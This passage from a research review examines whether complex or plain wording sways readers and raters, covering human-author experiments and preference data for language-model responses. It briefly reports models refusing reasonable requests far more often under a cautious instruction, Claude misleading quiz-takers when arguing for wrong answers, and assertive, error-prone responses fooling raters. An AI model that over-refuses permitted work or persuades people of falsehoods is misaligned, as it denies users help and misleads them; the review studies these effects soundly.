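Some evidence suggests that easy wording makes bad arguments more persuasive too. Many of the claims in the early experiments were fictitious, and readers still agreed with them more when the text was easy. According to Scharrer and colleagues, this happened even when the source was obviously not credible. In the 2021 experiment, students' agreement that natural causes are driving climate change rose by half a point after an easy text and barely changed after a difficult one.

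Warnings help only partly. Salzmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which labels marked a text as disputed by independent fact-checkers. The labels lowered agreement and made readers keener to consult an expert, but easy misinformation remained more persuasive than difficult misinformation. Telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial also reduced parts of the easiness effect without removing it.

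This isn't a good reason to write obscurely, because complex wording can also win undeserved agreement. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. In the quiz experiment, Claude's messages were wordier and harder to read than people's, and they also misled quiz-takers more. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for wrong answers, compared with 62.4% when people did and 70.2% for those who took the quiz alone.

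Knowledge gave quiz takers some protection against arguments for wrong answers. Those who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude less often afterwards. Most readers of popular science can't catch such errors, so they depend on the writer to say how good the evidence is.

Scharrer and colleagues note that people who simplify science often cut details and hedges along with the technical terms. Writers can keep both in plain wording. "The study had only 43 students, so the result may not hold up" uses no jargon, and readers can still see why they shouldn't be too sure of the result.

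## Why do the findings point in both directions?

The findings probably conflict mainly because researchers tested different kinds of complex wording, though no single explanation fits every result. Many of Oppenheimer's long words were wrong in context, while later researchers mostly used technical terms correctly. Readers also draw different conclusions from difficult wording depending on who wrote it and what they are judging.

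Chance may also explain part of the conflict, because Oppenheimer's samples were small and most of his p-values were borderline, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. In his experiment with a sociology abstract, the simpler version raised the author's rated intelligence by 0.44 standard deviations. In Markowitz's five-pair experiment, simpler versions lowered it by about 0.14. If the true effect were the same in both experiments, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time. That probability would be higher if Oppenheimer also ran unsuccessful experiments that he didn't publish.

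### Bad writer or knowledgeable writer?

A reader who struggles with a text can conclude that the author writes badly, but can also notice the rare words and conclude that the author knows a lot. Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025), in *Fluency shapes evaluations*, point out that readers may take an easy text as a sign of either a skilled writer or a simpleton. Their conclusion depends partly on their "naive theories", their everyday beliefs about what makes something easy or hard.

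Winkielman and Schwarz showed in 2001 that changing people's naive theory can reverse their judgment. They asked people to recall either four childhood events, an easy task, or 12, a hard one. They told some participants that childhoods are hard to remember when nothing bad happened. In this group, those who recalled 12 events judged their childhoods more positively than those who recalled four. The pattern reversed among participants who were told that poor recall is a sign of bad experiences.

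Remembering a childhood is very different from reading an essay. Also, a theory that allows either result doesn't predict much unless researchers know beforehand what people believe. Researchers could run a similar experiment on wording, telling some readers that the best scientists write simply and others that advanced ideas need technical terms. If naive theories explain the conflict, complex wording should lower the first group's opinion of the author and raise the second group's.

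Readers can also make both inferences at the same time. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, jargon made explanations harder to understand but still made their source seem more expert. A small overall effect could therefore be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. If rare words added 0.5 points to an author's rating and the difficulty of reading them took away 0.4, researchers would see a difference of only 0.1 points.

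This might explain why Markowitz's readers saw a large difference in complexity but only a small one in the writers' intelligence, although they may just have given wording little weight. Researchers could separate the effects of vocabulary and reading difficulty by changing one at a time. For example, they could keep the same words but make them harder to read with a bad font, or make the rare ones easier to understand with a glossary.

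### Do rare words indicate ability?

Knowing rare words is decent evidence of verbal ability. Nath describes research by Hayes on the Stanford-Binet, an intelligence test that includes 45 vocabulary words. Twenty-five of them appear less than once per million words of text, and another 13 don't appear at all in a standard frequency count based on five million words.

A vocabulary test measures which words people know, but a reader sees only the words they chose. Someone with a large vocabulary may prefer to write simply, and someone with a small one can use a thesaurus. Many of the Stanford students in Oppenheimer's poll said they used one.

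The evidence that word choice reveals ability is weaker. Pennebaker and King (1999) analysed essays by 838 students and compared other students' writing with their personality ratings and behaviour. They concluded that a person's style carries meaningful information, but the effects were modest. According to Yale Scientific, Pennebaker later examined stream-of-consciousness essays by about 8,000 students and found that those who often used causal words like "because" and negations like "not" and "never" tended to get good grades. Most of those words are short and very common.

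The research on student essays gives a rough idea of how useful rare words might be. The three features that McNamara and colleagues identified (varied vocabulary, rare words and complex sentences) together explained 6% of the variation in essay scores in a larger sample, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. Suppose a reader used a measure this good to guess which of two essays had scored higher. If the measure and the scores both follow a normal distribution, the chance of guessing correctly is:

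1/2 + arcsin(0.25) / π ≈ 0.5 + 0.08 = 58%

Rare words were only one of the three features, and a good essay score is not the same as high intelligence, so word choice alone is probably an even weaker sign of a writer's ability. The readers in Markowitz's study gave writers a little credit for complex wording, which may have been about right.

### Status and jargon

Jargon is a weaker sign of expertise if people also use it because they feel insecure. Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) analysed the titles of 64,000 dissertations and found more jargon in those from lower-status schools. This comparison alone can't show that status caused the difference, because students at different schools may study different subjects. But in experiments, putting people in a low-status position also made them use more jargon, even in live conversation. These people cared more about how the audience would judge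 them and less about being clear.

In *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use*, Galinsky, Brown and Anicich (2024) found a similar pattern in the titles of conference posters. Jargon use was related to both the status of the researchers' institutions and their rank among their co-authors.

*Is Jargon Most Often Used By People With Low Status?* reports that in one of the 2020 experiments, 41% of people in the low-status group chose a pitch full of jargon, compared with 29% of the others. If the two groups were the same size, a listener who heard the jargon pitch could be 59% confident that the speaker came from the low-status group (41 ÷ 70). That is only slightly better than a coin toss, so jargon doesn't show that a speaker is insecure, but it does make it harder to tell an expert from someone who wants to sound like one.

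This applies mostly to needless jargon. Brown and colleagues define jargon as specialist language that people use in place of more accessible wording, so an engineer who needs a precise term with no everyday equivalent isn't using jargon in this sense.

Readers may also judge the same words differently depending on who uses them. Brown told Columbia Business School that people are more likely to dismiss words as jargon when a low-status person uses them. This could help explain the conflicting findings, because Oppenheimer's applicants had an obvious reason to show off, whereas most readers in the later experiments believed they were judging scientists or medical experts.

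Warren, writing about the 2020 research, asked whether jargon convinces people that the speaker has high status or whether they see through it. The later experiments only partly answer this, because the researchers usually presented the writer as an expert from the start.

### What readers expect from a source

People may tolerate difficulty in a textbook that they would resent in a novel. Galak and Nelson (2011) tested this idea in three studies. According to their abstract, reproduced in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013), readers judged hard-to-read text to be of higher quality when they thought its source aimed to inform than when they thought it aimed to entertain.

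Galak and Nelson kept the vocabulary the same and made reading feel harder through the font and through "facial feedback", which means using a person's own facial expression to influence how something feels. The words therefore gave no extra clue about the writer's knowledge, which helps in studying how readers interpret difficulty but limits what we can conclude about long words. "Hydrolysis" is hard for most readers, but unlike a hard-to-read font, it also suggests that the writer has studied chemistry.

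The result also compares difficult text from two kinds of source. Difficult text could be more acceptable from an informative source than from the other kind and still be worse than easy text from the informative source, so the comparison doesn't show that making a report harder to read will improve its reception.

Readers' expectations explain some of the conflict. The later experiments used science and health texts, which readers expect to be informative and perhaps difficult. Difficulty may have seemed less appropriate in Oppenheimer's personal statements, which had to make a good impression. But the purpose of the text can't be the only explanation. Oppenheimer's sociology abstract was meant to inform as much as Markowitz's scientific summaries were, yet complex wording lowered the author's rated intelligence for the abstract and raised it for the summaries.

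How difficult readers expect a text to be may matter too. Winkielman and colleagues describe experiments in which material felt more familiar when it was easier to process than people had expected, even if it wasn't especially easy. They also note that a book that turns out to be too easy can disappoint a reader. A sentence that seems clear in a contract could seem laboured in a newspaper, so researchers comparing results should ask readers how difficult they expect a text to be before showing it to them.

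### Different judgments of the same writer

Some apparent contradictions disappear when researchers report each judgment separately. Zimmermann and Jucks found that jargon raised ratings of an expert's competence but lowered ratings of the expert's honesty and good will, so it would be wrong to conclude simply that jargon helps or hurts the writer.

Readers could have sensible reasons for this split. Nath summarises three motives that Levin, Giles and Garrett (1994) proposed for using formal words: to display competence, to show deference and to keep social distance. A patient who reads "antihypertensive" may think the doctor is knowledgeable, which should raise ratings of expertise, but also feel that the doctor isn't making much effort to be understood, which should lower ratings of benevolence. Readers could also suspect that the writer is trying to impress them, which would lower trust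 too.

None of this explains why Oppenheimer, in two of his experiments, and Markowitz got opposite answers to nearly the same question about intelligence. It also doesn't explain why the two largest jargon experiments had conflicting results on expertise.

### Misused, formal and varied words

Researchers have used "complex" to describe kinds of wording that have little in common. A reader could reasonably mark down an applicant for writing "I anticipate to go" and still give a doctor credit for writing "antihypertensive".

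Nath's pilot study comes closer to testing words that are correct but unnecessary. In one part, 247 students read short messages in which a member of a two-person team explained a choice between black-and-white patterns. Each message had an informal and a formal version, and no student saw both. The table shows average ratings of how competent each message seemed.

| Main formal words in the message | Informal version | Formal version |
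|---|---|---|
| evidence | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| decision, rectangle, accumulated | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| selected, collection, base, locale | 3.81 | 5.34 |
| perceived, central, moreover, base, collection | 5.75 | 4.36 |
| observed, rectangle, selected | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| incorrect, upper, center, rectangle, selected | 4.31 | 4.89 |

The formal version did significantly better in four of the six pairs. The difference for the fifth message wasn't significant, and the fourth message showed a large effect in the opposite direction. Nath suggests that the fourth message was too formal or too awkward.

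A labelling mistake seems at least as likely. Students also rated the version with "perceived" and "moreover" much less formal than the version with "felt" and "plus" (3.65 against 5.69), which is hard to believe. If someone swapped the two sets of ratings, the formal version actually did better five times out of six.

The third message replaces "that spot" with "that locale", the kind of change a student with a thesaurus might make. The formal version still scored 1.53 points higher, or about one standard deviation. So needlessly formal words can help a writer seem competent, at least to students judging a few chatty sentences. But most of the formal words were ordinary, such as "selected" and "evidence", so the result may only mean that writers benefit from sounding a little less casual.

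James Bradac and his colleagues tested the effects of lexical diversity, the range of different words a person uses, which a writer can increase without using any long words. *Three Language Variables in Communication Research* (Bradac, Bowers and Courtright, 1979) reviewed five studies of these effects. Speakers and writers with higher lexical diversity consistently seemed more competent, less anxious and of higher social class, and their messages seemed more effective.

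Bradac, Konsky and Davies (1976), in *Two studies of the effects of linguistic diversity*, found that low diversity reduced ratings whether the message was spoken or written and whether the situation seemed formal or informal. In their second study, they traced the effect to vocabulary and found that varying the sentence structures did not change the ratings.

These effects were much larger than most in the later experiments on complex wording. Bradac and colleagues report studies in which diversity explained 29% to 49% of the variation in sets of ratings. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.5% for intelligence in Markowitz's experiment, because each covers several ratings at once. The size of an effect also depends on how extreme the texts are, and one researcher might classify a text as high in diversity when another would classify it as low.

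Readers may have disliked repetition more than they liked a varied vocabulary. In a study with three levels of vocabulary diversity, listeners felt more similar to speakers with moderate or high diversity than to those with low diversity. Most of the other studies compared only two levels, so they couldn't show whether the benefit levels off or reverses when diversity is high. If repetition is the problem, a writer can fix it by cutting redundant sentences and doesn't need to look for synonyms.

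Bradac and colleagues also reviewed evidence on whether diversity is a good basis for these judgments. For anxiety, it probably is to some extent. People facing aggressive interviewers used much less varied language, and several studies found that anxious speakers repeated themselves more. But people who habitually used varied language varied it even more under moderate stress. For social class, they cite a 1975 study suggesting that class may not directly determine the range of a person's vocabulary, but listeners still inferred class from it.

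In one of the experiments, diversity of wording had a stronger effect when listeners had first learned that the speaker had high status. The researchers thought that students expected varied language from such speakers and rewarded or punished them accordingly. Repetitive wording may therefore hurt a professor more than someone in a low-status job.

### Obscurity mistaken for depth

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) suggests why some famously obscure thinkers are so admired. Readers who trust a writer assume that a difficult passage means something important. When they can't work out what it means, they blame their own limits and conclude that the idea must be profound. They then recommend the writer to others, who begin with even more trust, and the writer's reputation can grow far beyond what the ideas deserve.

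This is a theoretical argument rather than an experiment. It applies only to writers who already have authority, so it gives no reason to expect that an unknown applicant will benefit from being incomprehensible. Readers who know the subject may also recognise that an obscure passage is empty.

Oppenheimer's Descartes experiment is a rough test of Sperber's argument that obscurity can make a respected thinker seem deep. If that happened here, the harder translation should have lowered students' ratings less when they knew they were reading Descartes. Instead, it lowered them slightly more. But the experiment was small, and both translations were probably clear enough for students to follow the main idea, while Sperber's argument is about passages that readers fail to understand.

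Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, studied text with no clear meaning. In the first of four studies, they showed 135 people 60 grammatical but empty statements from a website that generates them, in either a normal font or an ornate script that was hard to read. Across the four studies, the difficult font generally made people less impressed by such text, so difficulty alone doesn't create an impression of depth.

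The researchers averaged ratings of how profound, believable, meaningful and understandable each statement was. A hard-to-read font could lower that average by making statements seem less understandable, even if they seemed just as profound. The font also didn't make the statements more obscure in Sperber's sense, because they were equally empty in both versions. To test the guru effect directly, researchers would need to vary both how obscure the wording is and whether a respected person appears to have written it.

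Cruz and Lombrozo's results are better evidence that people can mistake unfamiliar words for substance. Adding jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even when the jargon was invented. It had no detectable effect on complete explanations, perhaps because they had no gap that readers could imagine the jargon filling.

### One sentence in three versions

The explanations make different predictions about a sentence like this:

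| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain | Salt kills slugs by drawing water out of their bodies. |
| Technical | Salt kills slugs by osmotic dehydration. |
| Inflated | Salt exterminates slugs by extricating moisture from their anatomies. |

The technical version is correct and gives slightly more information to a reader who knows that osmosis is the movement of water through a membrane towards a more concentrated solution. The inflated version adds no information and misuses two words. "Extricate" means to free something from a difficulty, and "anatomy" means the structure of a body rather than the body itself.

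| Explanation | Who seems most intelligent or expert? | Who seems most trustworthy? | Which version gets most agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult text suggests bad writing | Plain writer | Plain writer, if readers link clarity with honesty | Plain |
| Rare words suggest knowledge | Technical writer, and also the inflated writer if readers miss the errors | No clear prediction | Technical, if readers defer to experts |
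| Readers expect difficulty from some sources | Technical writer in a biology journal, plain writer in a light gardening column | Same as for expertise | Same as for expertise |
| Formal words create distance | Technical writer, if the words also display competence | Plain writer | Depends on whether expertise or trust matters more |
| Misused words cause the penalty | Plain or technical writer, with the inflated writer last | Inflated writer last, if readers suspect showing off | No clear prediction |
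| Obscurity seems deep | Technical or inflated writer, but only if already respected | Same as for expertise | Same as for expertise |

The evidence comparing the plain and technical versions is fairly good. Readers would probably trust the plain writer more, and would be more likely to accept the claim if they understood the reason for it. They might also rate the technical writer as slightly more expert, though the largest experiment found no such effect.

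Readers' reaction to the inflated version is harder to predict. Oppenheimer's heavily inflated essays are the closest comparison, but he didn't include a version that used technical words correctly, so his results can't separate a dislike of difficult words from a dislike of mistakes. Researchers could separate the two by also testing readers' vocabulary. If errors cause the penalty, readers who know what "extricate" means should rate the writer lower, while those who don't might be impressed.

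A fourth version would be more informative: "Salt eliminates slugs by extracting moisture from their bodies." The wording is needlessly formal but correct. If difficult wording makes writers seem less intelligent, this version should score below the plain one for intelligence. If rare words suggest knowledge, it should score higher, and if only errors matter, the two should score about the same. Researchers could also describe the author as either a biology professor or a student applying for a place, since the effect of a writer's status on how readers judge needlessly formal but correct wording is largely untested.

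To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Markowitz's, the experiment would need about 800 readers for each version (2 × 7.84 / 0.14² = 800) if each person read only one sentence. It would also need many sentences besides the one about slugs.

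## Do people who rate model responses prefer plain or elaborate wording?

Raters seem to prefer plain wording to heavy jargon when two responses say the same thing. In ordinary preference data, where the responses also differ in content, those with more formal or varied wording win slightly more often than they lose, and readability scores tell us almost nothing about which response raters will prefer. These findings are compatible, because good responses may use more precise and varied words even if raters don't care about the words themselves. But the evidence against jargon comes mainly from one experiment with 91 usable pairs of responses.

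### Simple and complex responses in 2023

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early direct test in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They added a style instruction to some requests and did not show it to raters. Some instructions were to use short words and simple language, "as if you were talking to a child", and others were to use complex language, long words and technical terms, as an expert might. The rest were for a cautious, uncertain tone or an authoritative, persuasive one.

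Three groups of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged the 1,500 responses. The first group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second looked for errors, and the third rated how complex and how assertive each response was. Nobody worked in more than one group, so people couldn't adjust their overall scores to match their complexity ratings.

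Rated complexity correlated with overall quality at 0.53, and assertiveness at 0.68. Making responses more complex or more assertive raised their scores slightly, and the cautious responses scored worst. Taken at face value, the 0.53 correlation means complexity could account for 28% of the variation in quality scores, far more than wording explained in most of the experiments on human authors.

This result is not good evidence that raters dislike plain wording, because the simple condition asked for language suitable for a child. An adult who wants to make gin may dislike being addressed as a child but not mind short words. Armstrong's experiment on management professors had a similar problem, because his easy versions were easier to read than a newspaper.

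Second, complexity and assertiveness were entangled. Raters tended to see simple responses as less assertive, so part of the apparent reward for complexity may have been a reward for confidence. How large a part depends on the correlation between the two ratings, *r*:

link between complexity and quality among equally assertive responses = (0.53 − 0.68 × *r*) / (1 − *r*²)

The result is in standard deviations of quality per standard deviation of complexity. If the correlation between the two ratings (*r*) is 0.5, the result is about 0.25, less than half the original figure. If *r* is 0.78, it is zero. Hosking and colleagues describe "some correlation" between the two ratings, so complexity probably mattered less than its correlation with quality suggests.

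Third, the instructions may have changed the content. For example, the cautious instruction raised the share of responses that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%. The table leaves out refusals. The researchers also checked a sample of responses themselves to see whether accuracy had changed.

| Hidden instruction | Responses in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
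|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Accuracy is a weak explanation for the complex responses' higher ratings. The researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in the simple responses, but they checked only about 60 responses per instruction, and the percentages match 15 errors in 60 simple responses and 11 in 59 complex ones. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large (p of about .40). Crowdworkers who were told to look for errors and check facts online also missed most of them, so people who gave only an overall score probably did too.

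Assertiveness misled the crowdworkers more clearly than complexity did. They found the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, but when the researchers checked, those responses had about twice the error rate of the cautious ones.

### Responses that hardly differ

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one small model, Alpaca-7B, write five responses to each of 5,200 requests, then asked people and GPT-3.5 to choose between two responses at a time. On average, the preferred and rejected responses did not discernibly differ in length or in the number of different words they used.

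This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Hosking and colleagues. Bansal and colleagues used responses from a single model, didn't instruct it to vary its style, and capped each response at 128 tokens (the word fragments that models generate), or roughly 100 English words. Raters can't show a preference for plain wording when they choose between two similarly plain responses.

Similar average lengths can also hide preferences if raters favour longer responses to some questions and shorter ones to others. This could be true in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), which found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

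The way researchers ask for a judgment may also affect the result. Bansal and colleagues had people rate responses one at a time and, separately, choose between the same responses in pairs. The ratings implied a different choice from the one people made directly in 58% of comparisons, counting a tie as a separate answer. In some of these, people rated the denser response higher but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two. Hosking and colleagues collected ratings, so their method may have favoured complex responses more than a direct choice would have.

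### The Bradley–Terry model with a style term

Newer studies use much larger sets of votes, mostly from websites called arenas. A visitor types a request, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. To turn these votes into a ranking, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single quality score. Adding a style term lets them estimate how votes vary with wording or formatting:

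log-odds that A beats B = quality difference + γ × style difference

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. An even contest has log-odds of 0, and a 55% preference has log-odds of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. The coefficient γ (gamma) is the change in log-odds for each unit of style.

Suppose γ is 0.20, so each step up in formality adds 0.20 to a response's log-odds of winning. If A and B are equally good and A is one step more formal, A should win 55% of the time. If A's quality gives it a log-odds advantage of 0.50, it should win 62% of the time when the two are equally formal. If A is instead one step less formal, its log-odds fall to 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and it should win 57% of the time.

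Most leaderboards that adjust for style do not adjust for wording. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena.ai, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has adjusted its leaderboard for style by default since May 2025, but only for length, headings, lists and bold text. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) used similar measures in an earlier analysis and found that length mattered most.

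In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes on French responses from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They estimated the effects of 13 features at once, including wording. The last column of this table converts some of their results into a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

| One standard deviation more of… | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning |
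|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Long sentences, as a share of all sentences | −3.6% | 49.1% |
| Reading ease, by a French version of Flesch's formula | −0.8% (not significant) | 49.8% |

Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety by calculating the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words and averaging the results, which avoids penalising long responses. The link between variety and votes remained when they used another measure of variety (+12.7%), removed grammatical words (+11.7%) or left out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names (+13.3%).

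This doesn't show that raters like elaborate vocabulary. A response can score high by avoiding repetition, which the older experiments on spoken and written messages suggest people dislike, or by being specific. A response that recommends Brie, Comté and Roquefort has more varied wording than one that uses the word "cheese" three times, and it is probably more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the measure "richness" for this reason.

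The result for reading ease is also hard to interpret. The analysis included three overlapping readability scores, two of them designed for English, and overlapping measures can obscure each other's effects. The formulas are also poor measures of what people find readable. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared more than 20 measures with human judgments and found that topic and information content also affected those judgments. Language models matched the judgments better than the popular formulas did.

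Other studies haven't found a clear effect of readability either. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) examined where people and language models disagreed about responses from Chatbot Arena. Length helped predict the disagreements, but readability didn't. People and models may respond to readability in the same way, so this result doesn't show that readability has no effect on their ratings.

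In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), one of two systems wrote more readable responses on all 17 topics, and people preferred it on 13 of them even though it covered less of the relevant information. Plainer wording may explain this preference, but the preference wasn't significantly stronger on topics where the difference in readability was larger (correlation 0.27, p = .30). With only 17 topics, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.48 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a second batch of topics, people preferred the other system, though not significantly.

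### Formal and informal language

How formal or casual a response sounds (its register) is more clearly linked to raters' preferences than its readability is, but the link is small and depends on the setting.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, asked a language model which response in each pair was more formal, more verbose and so on, then checked how often people had chosen that response. They combined the results into a measure called strength:

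strength = (2 × share of those pairs in which people chose that response − 1) × share of pairs that differ on the trait

People slightly preferred formal language in MultiPref, a dataset in which several people and GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs of responses. Formality had a strength of 0.10 to 0.13 for people, which would mean that they chose the more formal response 55% to 57% of the time if every pair differed in formality. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.37, equivalent to 65% to 69%. Findeis and colleagues measured each trait separately, so people may have preferred formal responses partly because they were longer.

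Experts and non-experts had similar preferences for formal language, with a strength of 0.10 or 0.11 for experts and 0.12 or 0.13 for non-experts. The preference was slightly stronger in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, at 0.17.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find recurring differences between paired responses in seven datasets, and had a language model describe each difference. After leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, they estimated how each difference was related to which response was preferred, adjusting for length.

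In PRISM, a set of conversations with raters from many countries, a neutral, formal tone raised a response's win rate by 9 percentage points. On Reddit, informal language or slang raised it by 7 points. People who visit a forum for friendly advice may want a different tone from people who ask a chatbot about abortion or religion. The PRISM result also doesn't isolate formality, because the same category included avoiding inflammatory or partisan language. A rater who wanted a fair answer on abortion would have favoured those responses even if they didn't care about formality.

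Movva and colleagues also explain why datasets can show different preferences even when their raters have the same ones. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, so their style and tone varied a lot. Another dataset, Community Alignment, had one model write four responses that expressed different values, and these varied mostly in content. A dataset can show whether raters prefer formal wording only if it includes both formal and informal responses.

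Some raters also follow rules about complexity. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset annotated by professionals, complexity should usually have no direct effect on rankings. Annotators could mark a response down if it was much simpler or more complex than the request called for, such as a highly technical answer where an accessible one was possible. They could use their own preference about complexity only to break a tie. If plain and complex wording did equally well in such data, that might reflect the guidelines rather than the annotators' own preferences.

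### Rewriting the same response

A style term can't fully separate wording from quality, because the Bradley–Terry model gives each language model one quality score for all its responses, even though a language model answers some questions better than others. For example, it may write "basalt" when it can identify a rock sample and "dark volcanic rock" when it can't. If raters prefer the more informative response, the coefficient γ for rare words will be positive even if raters don't care about rarity.

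Adjusting for more features doesn't solve this and can make it worse. If good responses tend to be long because they are complete, removing the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that adjusting for formatting made their rankings agree better with tests of models' abilities. They recommend an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

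Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran such an experiment on jargon. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had the model GPT-4o answer each one. GPT-4o then rewrote its answer with specialist terms for a technical audience, and rewrote that version in simple, common words for non-experts. People compared the two rewrites, so any awkwardness caused by rewriting should affect both.

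In the example the researchers published, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" in the plain version, while in the jargon version it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis".

Three people from the United States or Britain judged each pair. The majority favoured the jargon version in 20.9% of the pairs that had a clear winner, which matches 19 out of 91. The 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts is about 14% to 30%, so even this small experiment is good evidence that the raters disliked this kind of jargon.

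Majority votes make the preference look stronger than a typical rater's. If each rater independently chose the plain version with probability *p*, the majority of three would choose it with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The majority would therefore favour the plain version 79% of the time if *p* were only about 70%. This is consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement figures, which imply that all three raters agreed on only about a third of the pairs.

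In ordinary training data, raters slightly favored jargon instead. The researchers examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a collection that developers use to train reward models, which predict raters' choices. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the response with jargon were +0.18, compared with −1.33 for the majority votes in the rewriting experiment.

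This contrast is the best evidence that the link between complex wording and preference in ordinary data comes partly from other factors. In natural responses, jargon may go with technical questions, more detail or better knowledge. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different questions and raters, and GPT-4o's jargon was probably heavier than what most models write unprompted. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses.

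Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. When two responses are nearly the same, people seem to judge them on the few details that differ. An experiment that compares a response with a reworded copy can therefore show whether raters like a kind of wording, but it probably exaggerates how often wording would decide a vote between responses that also differ in substance.

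The rewrites weren't a perfect test of wording alone either. In the printed example, the jargon version has 15 words and the plain one has nine. Complex text also often contains more information, which is why *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) measures jargon, information and length separately. The experiment tested jargon aimed at the wrong audience, so it doesn't show how raters would react to "utilize" in place of "use", or to a response full of rare or figurative words that aren't technical.

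### When language models do the rating

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper, so it matters whether the models rate wording as people do. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored the jargon version higher 47.5% of the time on average, far more often than people preferred it. The models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, which is no better than chance.

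Models can also exaggerate preferences that people have. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five language models pairs of responses with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, but two people are too few to show what raters in general prefer.

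*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes research in which models acting as judges favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text that a model can easily predict. This resembles processing fluency, the ease of reading that makes familiar wording pleasant for people. Models and people could still prefer different wording, because a phrase common in contracts or journal articles may be predictable to a model but unfamiliar to a person who has read far fewer of them.

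### A better experiment

As with student essays, a skilled writer could produce a plain version and a needlessly formal but correct version of each response, with the same facts, length and formatting. Someone who doesn't know the study's purpose should then check that neither version leaves anything out or sounds more certain than the other, since Hosking and colleagues found that assertiveness affects ratings even more than complexity does.

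The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of telling a true preference of *p* from an even split, with a two-sided test at the .05 level, it needs roughly this many comparisons:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two equally popular options.

| Share of raters who prefer one version | Log-odds | Comparisons needed |
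|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 780 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 196 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 49 |

So 100 pairs were enough to detect a strong dislike of heavy jargon, but would usually be too few to detect a 55% preference for slightly formal wording. A preference that small still matters to a developer who trains a model on many thousands of choices.

These figures assume that votes are independent, but 10 people voting on the same pair react to the same wording, so their votes are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, 780 votes spread over 78 pairs give only as much information as 780 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 410, independent votes. Adding pairs helps more than adding votes per pair. It also reduces reliance on a few texts, which was a weakness of Oppenheimer's experiments.

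Besides collecting votes, the researcher should ask raters which version is clearer, which seems to come from a more competent source and which is more likely to be correct. Their answers could distinguish between different reasons for the same vote. If raters think the formal version is more likely to be correct, although both contain the same facts, they are mistaking formal wording for accuracy. If they find it less clear but think its source is more competent, they are reacting as Zimmermann and Jucks's participants did to medical jargon.

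People don't judge the different qualities of a response very independently. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses to the wrong request, raters reported more factual errors in them, even though an off-topic statement isn't necessarily false. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations*, 62.2% of answers favoured the language model's article for clarity and 61.8% favoured it for persuasiveness. These figures are so close that people may have formed one overall impression and used it to answer both questions. The clarity result is also surprising, because the models' articles scored as harder to read on readability formulas.

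The order of the questions matters too. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall scores were more closely related to errors in the responses if they had checked for errors first. The safest design is to give each question to a different group, or at least to ask for the overall preference first.

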